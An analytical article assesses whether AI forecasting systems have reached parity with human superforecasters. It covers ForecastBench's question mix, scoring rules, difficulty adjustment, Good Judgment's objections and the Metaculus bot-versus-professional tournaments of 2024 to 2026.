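Paleka and colleagues also object that ForecastBench is heavily skewed towards security and defence. In a table they reproduce from the benchmark's paper, 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. These questions all follow one of two templates, asking either whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as riots, in a 30-day period than its recent average, or whether it will have more than ten times that average.

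But ForecastBench draws each round from that bank of 6,402 questions, and nobody has to answer them all. Karger and colleagues state that they sample equally from every source and try to balance the topics within each one. A round has 250 single dataset questions from five sources, so an equal split gives ACLED about 50, or a fifth of the dataset questions and a tenth of the overall score. This largely answers the objection about conflict questions. The market questions in the bank have a similar skew, with 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions about sport, and balancing the topics reduces that too.

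The objection to the templates is stronger. Half of the overall score depends on a few kinds of question about data series, including share prices, interest rates, chess ratings and the temperature at French weather stations. One example in the benchmark's paper asks whether Abbeville, in northern France, will be warmer on a later date than on 21 July 2024. One of the dates is 17 January 2025, so a forecaster who knows that January is usually colder than July can answer without judgment about current events.

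Other dataset questions are harder, but looking up a data series and working out a base rate helps with many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks language models may have an advantage over people at this. It also considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events. The institute plans new dataset questions for autumn 2026, along with questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability.

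A narrow test can still measure a broad ability. Paleka and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that includes many dog breeds but still helped models learn visual features that were useful for other tasks. They see little evidence that forecasting benchmarks are similarly general. But in 2024, models that people preferred in blind chat comparisons also tended to do better on ForecastBench (the correlation was −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better). This suggests that the benchmark measures more than familiarity with its question templates, but it doesn't show that a model that is good at forecasting share prices and riots will be good at forecasting a coup.

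### What the scores reward

Skill at forecasting rare events has little effect on an average Brier score. If a set of 100 questions contains 50 coin tosses and 50 events with a 5% base rate, a forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the rare events, for an average of 0.149.

Suppose one forecaster learns to predict the rare events perfectly but stays at 0.25 on the coin tosses. Its average score falls to (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster stays at 0.0475 on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, for an average of (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.099. The second forecaster ranks higher, though someone preparing for earthquakes or wars would much prefer the first.

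The log score narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. Knowing in advance whether a 5% event will happen improves the expected Brier score 19% as much as knowing the result of a coin toss, and the expected log score 29% as much. Neither score is wrong, but a single average can't suit everyone, so evaluators should also report results separately for rare events.

Calibration can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of them can give each a 1% chance and look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 wins. Another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins. This forecaster is more useful but looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the events given 10% happened and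 none of those given 0.5% did.

In this case, the better-informed forecaster gets the better Brier score, (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100, or about 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the other. Their accuracy is the same, because both thought every cardinal more likely to lose than to win and so were right on 99 questions out of 100.

The example also includes too few forecasts to judge calibration. At most one of the five front-runners can win, so the observed rate can only be 0% or 20%, never the stated 10%. If their combined chance really is 50%, one of them will win in about half of all conclaves, so over many conclaves the rate will average 10% and the forecaster will prove well calibrated. The objection is still right that calibration can't be the main measure of skill, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing more than the base rate.

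Wrongly recorded answers cause a smaller problem. Suppose a fraction η of the answers are wrong, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster knows those probabilities. The forecaster can expect a better log score by keeping every forecast between some limit *t* and 1 − *t* than by always stating the true probabilities, and the best limit is *t* = 2η/(1 + 2η). If 2% of answers are wrong, *t* is about 3.8%, and limiting forecasts this way improves the average log score by less than 0.001.

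A score is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the best result only by stating what they actually believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) first claimed that ForecastBench's index was strictly proper, as the Brier score is, but the institute then withdrew the claim. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by saying so and 70 by answering 100%. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, because the index takes the square root only after averaging across questions.

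The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. As Dominus explains, the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and the pool had become harder. A model's index from one month therefore can't be compared with the superforecasters' index from another.

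Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. If a system leads on all three, they would also want to measure its information advantage, for example by its profits on a prediction market. A system can't earn those profits by copying the market price, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to bet.

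## Whether live tests show parity with superforecasters

Paleka and colleagues consider live tests ideal for evaluating forecasters, but slow. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such tests against skilled people on ForecastBench, and Metaculus has done so in its own tournaments. In the second half of 2026, both reported no statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and the people.

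### Comparing scores from different years

ForecastBench's human scores all come from one round, on 21 July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters submitted forecasts on a set of 200 questions. Karger and colleagues reported that the superforecasters' median forecast beat the best model of the time by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). By August 2026, according to Dominus, 57 of the 90 market questions in that set had resolved, and ForecastBench had 521 results on dataset questions. Each dataset question asks for forecasts for up to eight dates, so those 521 results come from only about 110 questions. A share price that is up after 90 days is more likely to be up after 180, so the results amount to far fewer than 521 independent tests.

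The AI systems of 2026 answered entirely different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, and estimates both from everyone's results. AI models that took part in several rounds link forecasters who never answered the same question.

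Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and an old model scored 0.13 on the same questions. In a later round, the old model scored 0.15 and a new model scored 0.13. The new model looks 0.03 worse than the superforecasters, but the later questions were harder. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.03 and the new model beat the old model by 0.02, so the new model's estimated deficit is only 0.01.

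This assumes that the old model was equally good in both rounds, but Zhang and Stadie's work on backtests suggests that models tend to forecast worse as their knowledge goes out of date. If stale knowledge added 0.01 to the old model's later score, the new model would really be 0.02 behind. The institute limits the problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The prompts for dataset questions also include the latest value of the series, which should help older models, but any remaining bias would favour newer models.

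On market questions, forecasters are compared with the market price instead of the old model. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 on their questions and Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022 on its questions, so Cassi ranks higher. This comparison would be unfair if the market was easier to beat on one set of questions than on the other. Dominus found that forecasters beat the market by more when its price is close to 50%, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions only changed their edge from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Much more money has also flowed into prediction markets since 2024. If this has made prices more accurate, Cassi had a harder task than the superforecasters.

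In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But the adjustment was designed to rank many entries, and a claim of parity depends on the difference between two entries near the top.

### How the gap closed on ForecastBench

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked superforecasters first among the forecasters it compared, with an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better), and GPT-4.5 second, with 0.101. The general public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

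Those models had simple prompts and no access to news. The institute then let outside teams enter with any tools they liked, and by January 2026 two of them shared second place, scoring 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both entries in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi combined several models' forecasts and had a model reconsider the result when it differed a lot from the market price. This step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, so a good part of its standing came from the market.

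Grok's score was 0.102, no better than GPT-4.5's in October. The gap with the superforecasters had narrowed because their adjusted score had risen to about 0.085 without any new forecasts, so only the gap is worth following.

Early results can also reverse. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment pointed out that three of the four had fallen below them by mid-April. But in May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on the main leaderboard's dataset questions, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard.

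On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had "likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench". Cassi, an AI system, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. For the overall score, the institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin 41% of the time. The other three systems were about one standard error behind, which is weak evidence that the superforecasters were still better.

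None of these results is significant, but that does not show that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters, especially since the human sample is small and cannot grow much. The November 2026 projection was for equal scores. The July announcement required only that the difference not be significant, which is easier to achieve.

An equivalence test would be more informative, but its margin would have to be much tighter than the 0.081 that Schoenegger and colleagues used. A rough calculation from Dominus's published intervals puts Cassi's edge over the superforecasters on market questions at 0.005, with a 95% interval from about 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. Cassi would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01, and the interval just about includes a deficit as large as GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025.

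Even if more AI forecasts established Cassi's edge over the market exactly, the uncertainty in the superforecasters' 57 questions alone would leave an interval of about ±0.017. Only new human forecasts can narrow it substantially, and the institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with people who stopped forecasting in July 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's original research programme, found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment says an average of about eight people answered each ForecastBench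 question, while even a basic client commission gets at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in.

Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since a cheap system that matched its forecasters would threaten its business. But the facts about the 2024 round are not in dispute. In its announcement, the institute had already listed the age of the human data as a caveat, warned that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Good Judgment mostly objects to the headline. Its point about teamwork does add a limitation, because the benchmark compares AI with the median of people working separately. Even an exact tie would not show that AI matches superforecasters working as they normally do.

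Good Judgment's objection to the questions is harder to assess. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be approached mainly with statistics, while clients tend to ask about new situations with little data. Superforecasters may have a larger advantage on those client questions. Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to its forecasters in client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small.

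It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, which favours the superforecasters, but it normally makes only eight rate decisions a year, and a forecaster who is more confident than the market looks good whenever the likely outcome happens.

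A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than its members. That was a fair criticism of the comparison with GPT-4.5. It applies less to the 2026 leaders, since Cassi combines several models and xAI averages repeated forecasts. However, averaging one model's answers cancels fewer errors than averaging different people's.

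In July, Good Judgment also pointed out that professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly comparison on Metaculus. *AI Forecasting in 2026* described this as correct and added that most claims of AI matching the best humans relied on backtests whose results nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests. The next Metaculus results came out in September.

### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

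Metaculus avoids ForecastBench's main weakness by giving the same new questions to bots and people at the same time. It chose its ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, for their record on the site and the clarity of their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The Pros answered a random selection of these, 99 of which counted. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

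The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of Pros. Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten as the bot team. The best ten of 173 bots on any set of questions will include some that were lucky on those questions, so choosing them on the questions both groups answered would have inflated the bot team's score. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

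If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the Pros gave it *p*, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*). Zero means equal forecasts and a negative score means that the Pros did better. For example, if the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15. If it doesn't happen, they score +29, because they gave "no" 40% and the Pros gave it only 30%. The average over all shared questions has changed a great deal:

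| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Ben Wilson (2026) reported the latest score in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is estimated from that p-value. In Q2 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. The gap was about 1% in spring 2026 and negligible in summer.

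Metaculus warned against reading the spring tournament's result as a tie, for the same reason that a large p-value on ForecastBench does not prove parity. But these intervals also limit how large the difference could be, which the p-values do not. Both 2026 seasons would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, half the bots' deficit in Q2 2025, but would fail one with a margin of 2. So the bots' large deficit is gone, but either side could still have a small advantage.

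In the spring test, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. The bots made up most of that gap in the average score because many of their wins were bigger. They did better than the Pros on numerical questions (+3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), but there were only 27 numerical questions, so this may be due to chance. Good Judgment had criticised ForecastBench for leaving out numerical questions, which it said were closer to its clients' needs, but on this small sample, including them would not have helped the humans.

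Individual bots trailed the Pros by more than the bot team did. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. Parity on Metaculus therefore applies to a carefully chosen group of bots, and a single bot would probably do somewhat worse.

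Much of the recent progress seems to have come from the software built around the models. Metaculus runs its own bots, which search the news and answer one standard prompt. At least one of them reached the top ten in each earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th.

### The Metaculus Cup and two commentators

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the site's users. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places. Metaculus users had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%.

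With only about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reported in July that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were then in the summer Cup's top ten, and that one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. The Cup shows that bots can compete for first place, but the team comparison is much better evidence of their accuracy.

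Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likewise describes the Cup as closer to an exhibition than a strict contest. De Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He had expected human judgment to be decisive, but now sees it partly as a substitute for research that people don't have time to do. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in this too, though his conclusion is modest and the Metaculus results support it.

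Alexander went further in July, when he considered the best humans and bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans elsewhere. He also repeated an account from a founder with a product to promote, in which an AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Paleka and colleagues had suggested using trading profits to measure real information, but Alexander notes that a bot can also make money by checking hundreds of markets faster than any person could. The story therefore shows little about the AI's accuracy on a given question.

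In November, Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. "Equal" is a reasonable reading of the live results if it allows for a small gap, but "beat" is not yet. The institute did not claim that AI forecasters beat the best humans, and the Pros were still slightly ahead in the Metaculus results published twelve days later.

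Alexander's main concern is whether this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. These estimate how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and they were preparing a new benchmark.

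Causal forecasts are even harder to check. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election, a conditional forecast could link their victory to economic trouble they did not cause. No one can observe what would have happened if they had lost, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

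A third weak point, which AI shares with human forecasters, is predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Earlier in the summer, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2026.
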